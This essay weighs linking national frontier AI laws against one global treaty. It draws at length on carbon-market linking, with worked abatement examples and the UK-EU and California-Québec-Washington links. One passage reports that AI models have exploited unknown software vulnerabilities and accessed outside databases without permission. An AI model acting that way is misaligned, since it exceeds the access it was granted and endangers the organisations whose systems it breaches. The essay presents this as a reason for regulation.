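# Linking National AI Rules or Negotiating One Global Agreement

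## Two ways to make national AI rules match

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by compute, the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several governments now regulate the companies that build these models. The European Union does so through its 2024 AI Act. The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey of the three laws, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. China requires providers of many generative AI services to file with its internet regulator.

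These regimes developed separately, and a developer with customers in several places must comply with several of them. Governments could align them through a global agreement, a single instrument negotiated among many states that sets common obligations for all its members. Or each government could pass its own law and then link it to the laws of others. Under a link, one jurisdiction accepts permits, approvals, reports or payments made under another's regime. If Britain and Japan both licensed frontier models, for instance, a link would let a model with a Japanese licence be sold in Britain without a second examination. Governments can make links pair by pair, without bringing every state into one negotiation, but it is much less clear whether enough pairs would ever link to produce common rules.

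### Why one country's rules may fall short

An AI model can do harm outside the country where its developer works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is putting its AI law into practice, reports that AI models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed outside databases without permission. A vulnerability exists wherever the software runs, so a model released under lax rules in one country can endanger companies and hospitals in another. The second country can regulate what firms sell on its territory, but it has little control over what a foreign developer trains or releases elsewhere. Ziosi expects many governments to want to see proof of safety testing before deployment and to receive reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Companies or regulators abroad will hold much of that information.

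Restraint also puts a country at a disadvantage, because its developers spend money on tests and may release later than their rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and European frontier AI rules through June 2026, describes a US administration determined to win an AI race with China and remove regulation that might slow it down.

Suppose there are ten similar countries, and that a country adopting careful rules gives up 3 units but makes each of the ten, including itself, safer by 1. If all ten adopt the rules, each gains 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. A country that stays out while the other nine adopt them gains 9 and gives up nothing, while a country that adopts them alone gives up 3 to gain 1. Economists call staying out free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

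The numbers are invented, and assuming ten equal countries may make the problem look worse than it is. A country large enough to receive 4 units of benefit from its own rules would adopt them whatever the others did, so it is not surprising that some places already regulate. The worry is that they will regulate far less than all the countries together would want.

Developers can also respond by moving work to the jurisdiction with the lightest rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. A similar effect in climate policy is called leakage. *Linking Tradable Permit Systems* (Jaffe, Ranson and Stavins, 2009) uses the term for emissions that rise outside a regulated region because of the regulation inside it. How much AI work would move is hard to say, and it depends on which activity a rule covers. A developer can avoid a rule on training by training elsewhere, but it can avoid a rule on sales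 only by giving up customers in that jurisdiction.

### Licences, compute reports and levies

An AI licence is official permission that a developer needs before it trains, releases or uses a frontier model. U.S. lawmakers have proposed or discussed several versions, none of which is law. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before Congress, would bar anyone from deploying a system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer joined a federal testing programme and handed over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) on request. This is a mild form of licensing because the bill sets no pass mark. At the strict end, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026),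 in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as effectively a permit system. Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, but they had published no text when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on the talks in September.

China has something closer to a licence in force. Generative AI services that can sway or mobilize public opinion must file or register with local internet regulators, according to the regulatory news service MLex. The national regulator published details of 72 newly filed services on 13 May 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator may take down public services that have not filed. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that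 providers of services that imitate human interaction must also assess safety and report to provincial authorities before launch. These duties depend on what a service does in public and do not single out the most capable models, so a link between a Chinese filing and an American frontier licence would join two rather different requirements.

A compute report notifies an authority that a training run or computing facility has passed a set size. The EU already requires such reports for training runs. Its AI Act places its heaviest duties on models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 52 requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets that threshold. Reporting on facilities is less advanced in the United States, where the 2025 Senate bill would only require the Energy Secretary to outline proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud use.

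An AI levy is a charge on AI development or use, such as a fee per unit of compute. One example is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which reached the U.S. Congress in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens (small chunks of data) their models process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and care.

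Proposed AI levies do not share a unit, or even a purpose. Those in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) range from data-centre water fees to a charge on chip exports. Senator Kelly's bill prices "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate has moved to "which tax?" before lawmakers have settled what they want to achieve. This complicates linking levies, since a government that taxes AI to fund jobs has little reason to credit a payment that funded jobs in another country.

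A New York statute combines a registration duty with a small charge. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the regulator can identify who is building the model but can't judge from it whether the model is safe. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law, but this charge isn't designed to restrain developers.

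### Identical rules, equivalent rules and mutual recognition

National rules can match in more than one sense, and people who call for "harmonization" do not always say which they mean.

Identical rules impose the same duty in the same terms. For example, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. A developer can write one document for both states, but it still has to file its disclosure statement in New York and pay New York's charge. Identical text saves a company some work but does not by itself create a link.

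Rules are equivalent when they differ in wording or method but are close enough in effect. An equivalence finding is one authority's official decision that another jurisdiction's rules are close enough to its own, or strict enough, to stand in for them. New York's law has a small version of this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office that administers the law may approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. New York can accept a federal standard without the federal government accepting anything in return.

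Under mutual recognition, two authorities accept each other's approvals or test results, although their rules may differ. In the British and Japanese case above, Britain might require tests for help with biological weapons and Japan tests for cyberattacks, but each would still accept the other's licence. This requires more trust than identical rules do, because each government lets in models that its own tests might have stopped.

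Rules can also become similar without a link or a treaty. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a set of company commitments, and found that all nine share a core of a written safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes this to the same experts, companies and campaigners working on the texts at the same time. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio backed a California bill, which the governor vetoed, and soon afterwards he chaired a working group on the European code.

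The rules are less alike in which models they cover. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶ and add a test of $500 million in annual revenue. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models exceeded the higher threshold and about fifteen more fell between the two. By that estimate, the EU rules cover roughly six times as many models, though the duties look much the same on paper.

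### The carbon-market comparison

Governments have already used linking in climate policy. In a carbon market, a government sets a cap, the total number of allowances it will issue for a period, and each allowance permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Companies trade allowances and must hand in enough to cover their emissions. When two governments link their markets, each accepts the other's allowances, much as two AI regulators might accept each other's licences. The comparison is imperfect because AI licences look more like technical standards than allowances, and AI levies are taxes. *Post-Durban Climate Policy Architecture Based on Linkage of Cap-and-Trade Systems* (Ranson and Stavins, 2012) acknowledges in a footnote that governments can also link carbon taxes or technical standards, but that these are harder to link than markets. So if carbon markets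 have proved difficult to link, AI regimes should probably be more difficult.

The economists Judson Jaffe, Matthew Ranson and Robert Stavins were among those who proposed linking as a bottom-up route to climate cooperation because of slow progress in the United Nations talks. Countries had signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but twenty years later, Ranson and Stavins wrote, negotiators had still not produced an arrangement that combined broad participation with significant emission cuts at reasonable cost. The 2011 conference in Durban ended with a non-binding call for a new treaty by 2015. By then, carbon markets were running or under construction in Europe, California, New Zealand, South Korea and elsewhere. Their governments had a motive to link them because trade between markets lets companies make the cheapest cuts first.

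In their 2009 article, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that links could serve as a stand-alone system, a stepping stone to a global agreement, or one part of such an agreement. They thought a stand-alone system would work over the long term only if the big emitters, including the United States, the European Union, China and India, had at least an implicit understanding about targets and about incentives to take part. They called it "an open question" whether these emitters could reach that understanding without central negotiations.

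### What "more reliably" means

The same article judges a system of links by whether its members set sufficient targets, whether enough key countries take part, and whether they comply. These three tests also apply to AI, but a comparison with treaties needs two more, whether an arrangement ever starts and whether it survives, because some do not.

- Whether the arrangement comes into being. Bills, drafts and declarations of intent do not count until something binds somebody.
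- How much of the risky activity it covers. The number of member countries is a poor guide here. Only a handful of companies have the resources to build frontier models, so a pact among forty states that host none of them would cover almost nothing, and a link between the right two might cover a lot.
- How strict it is. A duty to file an address and a duty to pass a safety test can both go by the name of regulation. CSIS regards the measures that recur across today's frameworks as a minimum common denominator, which is a warning about rules that everybody finds easy to accept.
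- Whether members and developers obey it. Penalties give a first indication. New York's statute sets $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, on top of any other liability; the 2025 Senate bill sets at least $1 million a day for deploying a model outside the testing programme. Governments that break their word to each other are harder to fine.
- Whether it lasts. The testing programme in that bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a partner can leave a link or a treaty.

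The scores on these tests roughly multiply. Suppose a global agreement has one chance in five of happening and would cover 90 percent of frontier training, while a set of links has four chances in five and would cover 20 percent. If the two are equally strict, durable and well obeyed, the expected coverage is 18 percent for the agreement and 16 percent for the links, even though the links are four times as likely to happen. If the links would cover 40 percent instead, their expected coverage rises to 32 percent.

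Multiplying by the share of activity the rules cover still overstates the protection that partial coverage gives. Protection may not rise in proportion to that share, because a single developer outside the rules could cause the harm they are meant to prevent, and strict rules can push work to places that have none.

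## How two carbon markets are linked

A government links its carbon market to another by letting companies hand in the other market's allowances as well as its own. The change takes only a few lines of law, but it lets money and emission cuts move across a border, so governments tend to spend years comparing rules before they make it.

### One-way, two-way and indirect links

In a one-way link, one market accepts the other's allowances, but the other doesn't accept its allowances. Norway made such a link in 2005, when it let its companies use allowances from the EU Emissions Trading System, the EU's carbon market. It joined that market three years later. Ranson and Stavins (2014), in *Linkage of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Systems*, point out that a one-way link has an effect only if the foreign allowances are cheaper. Companies then buy them until the two prices meet.

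In a two-way link, each market accepts the other's allowances, so their prices converge, whichever market started out cheaper. California and Québec have been linked this way since January 2014.

Carbon markets can also affect each other without an agreement if both accept credits from the same third source. New Zealand and the EU both accepted credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that rewarded emission-cutting projects in developing countries. New Zealand set no limit on these credits, so its allowance price largely followed the credit price, which depended on the EU price. When EU prices collapsed in 2011 and 2012, New Zealand's fell with them. A recession was also under way, but Ranson and Stavins doubt that New Zealand's price would have fallen as it did on its own. New Zealand had no say in how many allowances the EU issued.

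Governments can limit a link. Of the markets that Ranson and Stavins compared, only New Zealand's let companies cover more than 20 percent of their emissions with outside credits, and few of the others allowed more than 10 percent. A government can also set an exchange ratio, so that a company must hand in, say, 1.2 foreign allowances in place of one domestic allowance. Limits like these protect a government from a large inflow of cheap permits, but they also reduce the savings from linking.

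### Why trade equalizes prices

In a simple example, two jurisdictions, A and B, cap emissions, which forces companies to abate, meaning to cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been. A must abate 30 units and B must abate 20. Companies make the cheapest cuts first, so each further unit costs more than the last. The cost of one more unit, called the marginal cost, is 2*a* in A and *a* in B, where *a* is the amount that jurisdiction has already abated.

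Without a link, A's thirtieth unit of emissions cuts costs 60. A company there would pay up to 60 for an allowance to avoid that cut, so the allowance price is 60. The price in B is 20. The marginal costs add up to *a*², or 900, in A and *a*²/2, or 200, in B, for a combined cost of 1,100.

Once A and B accept each other's allowances, a company in A that faces a cost of 60 can pay a company in B somewhat more than 20 to make an extra cut and hand over the allowance it no longer needs, which leaves both better off. Each such trade lowers the marginal cost in A, where companies now abate less, and raises it in B, where they abate more. Trading continues until the two marginal costs are equal, so that 2*a* in A equals *a* in B, with total abatement still at 50. A then abates 16.7 units and B abates 33.3, at a price of 33.3. A buys allowances from B to cover the 13.3 units it no longer abates.

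| | A, unlinked | A, linked | B, unlinked | B, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units abated | 30 | 16.7 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Allowance price | 60 | 33.3 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Cost of abatement | 900 | 277.8 | 200 | 555.6 |
| Paid to the other side | 0 | 444.4 | 0 | −444.4 |
| Net cost | 900 | 722.2 | 200 | 111.1 |

Together, the two jurisdictions still cut emissions by 50 units, but the total cost falls from 1,100 to 833. A gains 178 and B gains 89. A one-way link in which only A accepted B's allowances would produce the same figures, because nobody in B wants to buy A's more expensive allowances. The allowance price for B's companies would rise by two thirds without B's government having agreed to anything, unless the government stopped them from selling allowances abroad.

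A gains twice as much as B because its marginal cost rises twice as fast. Verde, Galdi and colleagues (2020), in *Emissions trading systems with different levels of environmental ambition*, show that this holds generally: the side with the steeper cost curve gets the larger share of the gain. The common price also ends up closer to the old price on the flatter side. A big market usually has the flatter curve because it has more places to find cheap emissions cuts. When a small market links to a big one, the small market therefore tends to see the larger price change and get most of the benefit.

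Some companies in each jurisdiction lose. A company in B that used to buy 5 allowances for 100 now pays 167 for them. A company in A that could cut emissions cheaply and sold its spare allowances at 60 each now gets 33.3 each, and an investment in A that would cut emissions at a cost of 50 a unit no longer pays for itself. Ranson and Stavins expect politicians to care more about these groups than about the total, and to worry about how a payment of 444 to foreigners will look to voters.

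Ranson and Stavins cite an estimate that companies in the EU market saved at least €280 million in 2008 and 2009 by buying Clean Development Mechanism credits instead of making more expensive cuts at home. Even so, many links that would have saved money never happened. California did not link with the EU or with the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a joint market of northeastern US states. It gave the collapse of EU prices as a reason for not pursuing a link with the EU. A wide price gap makes a link worthwhile, but a government with high prices tends to see low prices elsewhere as a sign of weak rules.

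This may be why several of the largest arrangements came early. The EU countries, the northeastern US states, and California and Québec all negotiated theirs before anyone knew what their separate carbon prices would have been, so nobody could yet tell who would be paying whom.

### Finding the other market acceptable

A government that accepts foreign allowances relies on another government's cap, emissions measurement and enforcement. Some laws, such as California's, therefore require a formal finding of equivalence first. California has just applied this requirement to Washington.

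Washington opened its carbon market in 2023 and designed it for linking from the start. California, Québec and Washington signed a linkage agreement in June 2026, but California law forbids the state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board, to link until the governor has made specific findings about the partner's market. *Governor Newsom announces key step forward in California plan to link carbon* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the regulator asked for the findings in early September, the Attorney General gave the advice that the law requires, and the governor made the findings on 21 September. The regulator had to wait for these findings before it could begin the public rulemaking that will complete the link.

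Washington spent three years on analysis and public engagement, then changed its regulations to make them compatible, including its rules for auctions, according to the Washington Governor's Office in *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps* (2026). Québec was still updating its regulations in September. The three governments expect to link their markets in 2027, about four years after Washington's opened, even though all of them wanted a link and one had built its market for that purpose.

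Legal authority can be an obstacle to linking, whatever the quality of the rules. Ranson and Stavins knew of no state or province that had linked with a foreign nation, and they quoted Mary Nichols, then California's chief air regulator, on how hard the legal questions would be. States and provinces have linked with each other instead. California and New York would presumably face the same difficulty if they tried to link their AI laws with the EU's.

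### Aligning the rules

Two carbon markets can be linked without having the same rules on everything. *Linking Emissions Trading Systems* (Kachi, Unger and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the research for a forum of governments that run carbon markets. It found that linked markets can cover different industries and gases, and that one can give allowances away while the other auctions them, although companies that have to pay may complain about rivals that don't.

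The effects of other differences also spread through the link. If one market lets companies borrow allowances from future years and its partner does not, companies in the partner market can buy from those that have borrowed, so in effect everyone can borrow. Differences in the caps matter most, because cheap allowances flow from the market with the looser cap into the stricter one, and because a government may have a reason to loosen its own cap.

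A price floor is particularly hard to keep in only one of two linked markets. Most floors work through auctions, where the government refuses to sell allowances below a set price. Suppose A in the example has a floor of 40 and B has none. The linked price would otherwise be 33.3, so A's government has to hold back allowances until the price rises to 40. At that price A abates 20 units and B abates 40, for a total of 60 instead of 50, so A's government has left 10 allowances unsold. B's companies now pay 40 because of a floor their own government did not set. If B's cap were so loose that its cheap allowances could supply both markets, the price would stay below 40 however many allowances A withheld, and A's floor would have no effect.

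Britain is about to give up its minimum auction price, or floor, for this reason. It left the EU market at the end of 2020 and opened its own, with a floor, in 2021. The UK ETS Authority, which runs the British market, decided to keep the floor and raise it with inflation for as long as the market stood alone. According to the Authority, the floor rose from £22 to £28 a tonne for the auction of 8 April 2026. On 20 November Britain and the EU concluded an agreement to link their markets, and the floor will end when the link starts. Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that a floor in only one part of a linked market would be neither practical nor desirable.

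Losing the price floor matters little at today's prices. Reuters' *What are the UK and EU carbon markets and what does linking* (2026) put the British price at around £60, more than twice the floor. The floor was insurance against a slump, and New Zealand's experience suggests that a small market may need such insurance more after a link than before it. Britain will still have some protection from the EU's Market Stability Reserve, which takes allowances off the market when a large surplus builds up, but another legislature can change that mechanism. Josh Burke, a climate policy researcher, told the UK Parliament that Britain would probably have to move towards the EU's way of managing supply.

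Some of the alignment extends well into domestic industrial policy. Both markets give free allowances to industries that face foreign competition. From 2028, Britain intends to phase these out on the EU's timetable for goods covered by the EU's carbon border levy, as Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026) reports. Some of the less efficient plants must also produce plans to reach climate neutrality by 2050, or risk losing 20 percent of their free allowances in each of three years. Britain got some concessions, including permission to keep using some of its own calculation methods until 2030.

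Rules that match when two markets are linked can diverge later. Switzerland and the EU have mostly dealt with this by negotiating over each new EU law as it comes. SPICe Spotlight's *Groundhog Day* (2025), from the Scottish Parliament's researchers, quotes a think tank as saying that this method has proved so cumbersome that both sides want to replace it. The British agreement instead uses dynamic alignment, which is a duty to change one's own rules whenever the partner changes the matching ones. When Britain and the EU announced in 2025 that they intended to link their markets, ICAP, the forum for which Kachi and colleagues wrote, called dynamic alignment a key pillar of the planned link.

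### Joining registries and auctions

A registry is the electronic record of who owns each allowance. Two governments can agree to accept each other's allowances, but companies can't trade them across the border until the registries can exchange them securely. If a registry credited the same allowance to two owners, companies could use it to cover two tonnes of emissions.

Switzerland and the EU began talks on linking their carbon markets in 2011 and signed an agreement in November 2017. It took effect on 1 January 2020, and the registries began exchanging allowances that September. CFP Energy, a firm that advises companies on buying allowances, stresses that the negotiations lasted nearly nine years even though both governments were committed to the link. Linking should have been easy, because Switzerland is a small neighbour with close economic ties to the EU and the same kind of market.

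Britain and the EU hope to move faster. They committed to a link in May 2025 and finished negotiating 18 months later. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026), the British government's guide to the deal, gives 1 January 2028 as the target start date. Companies would first be able to use either side's allowances for their 2027 emissions, which they would have to cover by 30 September 2028. Engineers and officials will spend 2027 connecting the registries and agreeing standards for data and security.

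Linked markets may also hold joint auctions. California and Québec planned theirs for the first year of their link, and Washington will add its allowances to the same sales, so that all three governments sell at one price. Joint auctions are not essential, because prices converge if companies can trade freely, even when each government sells separately. But a shared auction ties the governments' revenues together, and a government that leaves must set up its own sales again.

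The British and Washington links are not yet operating. Fella (2026), in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, a briefing for British members of parliament, notes that the British text is still a draft awaiting legal checks, translation and signature. It also cannot enter into force until both sides ratify two other agreements, one on food standards and one on a youth exchange scheme, so a dispute over young people's visas could delay the carbon market link. The two sides could agree to apply the text provisionally before ratification. Of the links discussed here, only California–Québec and EU–Switzerland are already binding.

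### Terms for leaving

Linked markets need rules for ending the link, partly because companies save allowances for later years. Suppose a British steelmaker holds 10,000 EU allowances when the link ends. If Britain stops accepting them, the steelmaker can still sell them in the EU, but it has to buy British ones at the market price. If Britain keeps accepting them, companies can continue to cover British emissions with allowances from a market that Britain no longer trusts. Kachi and colleagues cite research on whether governments should treat saved allowances differently depending on where they came from.

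Under the British agreement, either side can end the link by giving notice. The link also ends if the main trade agreement between Britain and the EU ends, unless they decide otherwise. Disputes go to independent arbitrators, and if one side ignores a ruling, the other may suspend obligations under the carbon, food or trade agreements. This lets each side punish a breach without ending the link, with penalties that can extend well beyond the carbon market. It also means that disputes about other matters can disrupt the carbon market. Kemi Badenoch, who leads Britain's opposition Conservatives, wants to scrap carbon levies on industry, so a change of government could test these terms. Elected leaders elsewhere have pulled out of carbon markets before.

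### The border levy as a reason to link

Besides the savings from trade, linking offered Britain the prospect of exemption from the EU's carbon fee on imports, which may have been the main benefit. Since January 2026 the EU has charged this fee on steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The fee is meant to protect European producers from rivals who pay less for their emissions. British goods should be exempt once the link is working, provided that the EU passes the necessary legislation.

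The British government estimates that the levy applies to exports worth £6.5 billion. The saving from an exemption will be much smaller. The industry group Energy UK puts it at around £800 million a year, according to Reuters. Britain will introduce its own border levy in January 2027 and intends to exempt EU goods from the first day, a year before its exporters can expect the same exemption from the EU.

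However, British companies will pay more for allowances. UK in a Changing Europe (2025), a research network, expected the link to raise the British price to the EU's, as happens in the two-market example when a small market with low prices joins a large one with high prices. It also expected the wider benefits to outweigh this cost. Ship & Bunker calculated that British allowances were on average 21.8 percent cheaper than EU ones in the first half of 2026. By 20 November, when the EU price was about €82, the gap was roughly 12 percent, based on Reuters' conversions into dollars. Traders who expected a link would have bought British allowances in advance, which would explain some of the narrowing, but other factors also affect these prices.

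It is hard to say how much the border levy contributed to the deal. Forty industry bodies asked for a link in April 2021, nearly five years before the levy took effect, because they wanted a larger and steadier market. The two governments had already promised in their trade agreement to give linking "serious consideration", but they committed to it only in May 2025, when the levy was months away and Britain had a new government that wanted closer relations with the EU. The levy and the change of government probably both mattered. The levy at least put a yearly cost on staying out, which the promise of cheaper emission cuts did not.

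The EU has used access to its market in this way before. Ranson and Stavins report that many eastern European countries would have preferred to stay out of the carbon market but had to join it as a condition of EU membership. From 2013 the EU also stopped accepting credits from new projects outside the least developed countries, which excluded new projects in China and India. EU documents suggest that it did this partly to push large emitters to build their own carbon markets.

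### When the smaller party adopts the larger one's rules

Linking is supposed to be the bottom-up route, and Britain's link with the EU partly fits that description. Britain built its own market, its companies asked for the link, and it can leave. Under the terms agreed in 2025, as summarized in IISD's *Why Linking EU and UK Emissions Trading Systems Is a Win–Win*, Britain will still base its cap on its own climate laws, but the cap must be at least as ambitious as the EU's.

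Once the link is running, though, the EU will write most of the new rules. Britain may comment while the EU is preparing a law, which the British government calls "decision-shaping", but it will have no vote on it. If Britain then refuses to follow the law, the agreement lets the EU take "appropriate temporary measures". The EU's own court will decide questions about the meaning of EU law. Britain will also pay towards the EU's policy costs. The Hansard Society, which studies how Parliament works, told Parliament that Britain has most influence before the EU makes a formal proposal, and that Parliament lacks the structures to take part at that stage.

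Defenders of the deal can reply that Britain would otherwise have had to pay at the border without being consulted at all. That is a good argument for signing, but it also means Britain is accepting the market's rules because staying out would be too expensive. In a treaty negotiation, a country can usually refuse to be bound by a new obligation it dislikes. A treaty may therefore give a small country more say over later rules than a link does, even though treaties are supposed to be the top-down option.

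The North American arrangement is less one-sided. Washington rewrote its regulations to fit the existing market, but Québec has been revising its own too, and California, Québec and Washington cannot make one another's laws. Both patterns depend on at least one party being willing to change its rules. Ranson and Stavins found that being close neighbours was the best single predictor of a link, and the neighbours that linked with the EU have also been much smaller than the market they joined. The EU and California have each linked with others but not with each other, so the links made so far give little idea of how two large powers would decide whose rules to follow. The two most important jurisdictions in AI are the United States and China, and it is difficult to picture either agreeing to copy the other's future rules without a vote on them.

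## How links weaken caps, and how they end

After a link, each government usually still decides how many allowances to issue. Once foreign companies are willing to buy them, a government can earn money by issuing a few more.

### Why a linked government might issue more allowances

In the example of markets A and B, A has to abate 30 units and B has to abate 20, and linking brings both to a price of 33.3. Suppose B's government then issues 10 more allowances, so that B has to abate only 10. Without a link, B's cost would fall from 200 to 50, a saving of 150. With the link, total abatement falls from 50 to 40 and the price falls to 26.7. B's companies abate 26.7 units at a cost of 356 and sell 16.7 allowances to A for 444. B now earns 89 overall, whereas under the link it paid 111 before the extra allowances, so it saves 200 instead of the 150 it would have saved without the link.

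A's net cost also falls, from 722 to 622, because the allowances it buys are cheaper. The harm comes from the 10 extra units of emissions, which don't appear in anybody's accounts.

Whether B issues extra allowances depends on how much climate damage the added emissions would cause in B. If each extra unit of emissions causes 20 of damage there, five extra allowances would cause 100. They would save B 87.5 without a link and 111 with one, so B would issue them only if it were linked.

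The effect in A is the reverse. Issuing 10 more allowances would save A 500 without a link but only 367 with one, because A can already buy allowances for much less than its own cuts used to cost. So a link strengthens the temptation to issue extra allowances in the market that had the lower price and weakens it in the market that had the higher price.

### Helm's model of self-interested caps

Together, these two effects could raise or lower emissions. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) compares the caps that self-interested governments choose when companies can and can't trade allowances abroad.

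In the model, each government first decides how many allowances to issue, taking the other governments' choices as given, and then companies trade. Let *e* be a country's emissions and *q* the number of allowances it issues. Let *G*′ be what its economy gains from emitting one more unit, which equals the cost of abating that unit, and let *D*′ be the damage that one more unit does to the country.

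Without trade, a government issues allowances until the last one is worth as much to its companies as the damage it does:

*G*′ = *D*′

With trade, companies in every country emit until *G*′ equals the common price, *p*. Each government then issues allowances until

*p* + *p*′ × (*q* − *e*) = *D*′

Here *p*′ is the change in the price when a government issues one more allowance, and it is negative. For a country that sells allowances, *q* is greater than *e* and the second term is a loss, because each new allowance lowers the price of the others it sells. The second term is a gain for a country that buys allowances, because a lower price reduces its bill.

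D'Amato and Valentini (2011), in *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*, added up this condition across all countries. Sales and purchases cancel out, which leaves a price equal to the average of the countries' marginal damages. Countries with below-average marginal damages sell allowances to those with above-average damages.

The caps in the example are those A and B would choose without trade if a unit of emissions did 60 of damage in A and 20 in B. If the governments choose again knowing that companies can trade, the price will be 40, the average of the two damage figures. A then abates 20 units and B abates 40, for a total of 60 instead of 50. A issues 20 fewer allowances than before and buys 30 from B. B issues only 10 more, so total emissions fall by 10.

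If the damages are swapped, so that A suffers 20 and B suffers 60, A would abate 10 units without trade and B would abate 60. With trade, the price and total abatement are again 40 and 60, so this time emissions rise by 10.

| Damage per unit of emissions | Total abated, caps chosen without trade | Total abated, caps chosen with trade | Total abated, caps chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in A, 20 in B | 50 | 60 | 120 |
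| 20 in A, 60 in B | 70 | 60 | 120 |

Whether trade raises or lowers total emissions depends on the slopes of the cost curves. Trade raises the price in the country that suffers less damage and lowers it in the country that suffers more. If the low-damage country has the flatter curve, as B does in the top row, the higher price adds more abatement there than the lower price removes in the other country. When damage per unit is constant and marginal costs rise in a straight line, total emissions therefore fall if the low-damage country has the flatter curve and rise if the high-damage country does. Helm found no general answer to whether trading reduces pollution, though it does save money.

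The result in the last column of the table is much clearer. If the governments chose their caps together, they would count the damage to both countries and set the price at 80. D'Amato and Valentini show that separately chosen caps always allow more emissions than jointly chosen ones. They also show that some governments might lose from joint caps and refuse them, and that extra allowances can't always persuade those governments to accept.

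A's government might not want the link on these terms. In the top row, it spends 400 on abatement and pays B 1,200, a total of 1,600, compared with 900 without the link. The 10 units of avoided emissions are worth 600 to A, so the link leaves it 100 worse off. If the caps had stayed at their old levels, A would have gained 178. A would be wise to get a promise about B's cap before signing.

### Whether governments would undo the effect

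Two later papers disagree about how much a link between self-interested governments could achieve. In *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes*, Godal and Holtsmark (2010) pointed out that buying countries in Helm's model can abate more only by issuing fewer allowances, which raises the price of all the allowances they import. At a price of 40, A suffers 60 of damage from each unit it emits, so it would like to abate more. A tax on domestic emissions would let it do so without issuing fewer allowances. By the same logic, B would subsidize its own emissions.

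Godal and Holtsmark prove that if every government can tax or subsidize as it likes, each country emits as much as it would have without trade. In their two-country illustration, total emissions are 4⅔ units without trade, 4 with trade, and 4⅔ again once governments can use taxes. In the example of A and B, total abatement would return to 50, and A would pay B 622 for allowances that changed neither country's emissions.

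Carbone, Helm and Rutherford (2008), in *The Case for International Emission Trade in the Absence of Cooperative Climate Policy*, were more hopeful. They simulated a world economy of six regions whose governments chose both whether to trade and how many allowances to issue. The best trading groups cut emissions almost twice as much as the same governments did without trade, and achieved more than half the cut that would have been best for the world. Those groups were small and paired rich buyers with China or the former Soviet Union. With few sellers, each had a reason to hold back allowances to keep the price up.

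Carbone and colleagues warn against treating these figures as precise estimates, and the governments in their model can't adjust taxes strategically. Real governments tax and subsidize fuel, though probably not with the precision that Godal and Holtsmark assume. A link might therefore reduce emissions somewhat, but neither paper gives much reason to expect it to replace an agreement on caps.

### Four political obstacles

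Governments also need voters and industries to accept a link. In *A balance of bottom-up and top-down in linking climate policies*, Green, Sterner and Wagner (2014) identify four obstacles, which they think resemble the ones that stalled the UN climate talks.

- Governments differ in ambition. A government that worries about costs may set a loose cap as a precaution, or loosen it later.
- They have other domestic aims. The EU wanted its carbon market to help move its economy away from fossil fuels over the long term, so a flood of cheap foreign allowances could defeat part of the purpose even while saving companies money.
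- Someone has to pay foreigners. Purchases of Clean Development Mechanism credits approached $10 billion a year in 2006 and 2007. Most of the money came from the EU and went to China, often to industrial gas projects, and the EU later restricted the credits it would accept.
- Each government loses some control over its rules. A design mistake in one market affects its partners, and groups that profit from the terms of a link will resist changing them.

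On the first obstacle, they compare linking without agreed targets to a monetary union in which every member may print money. A country that prints notes can spend them at full value, while the inflation spreads across the union. Likewise, a country that issues extra allowances keeps the revenue but shares the damage with the other linked countries. The comparison fits small countries best, because their sales hardly move the price, so they can sell each extra allowance for nearly its full value.

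In an earlier draft, *The politics of market linkage* (2014), the same three researchers argue that political resistance to linking grows with its economic benefit. Two markets with similar starting prices would have little money to argue over, but also little to gain from linking.

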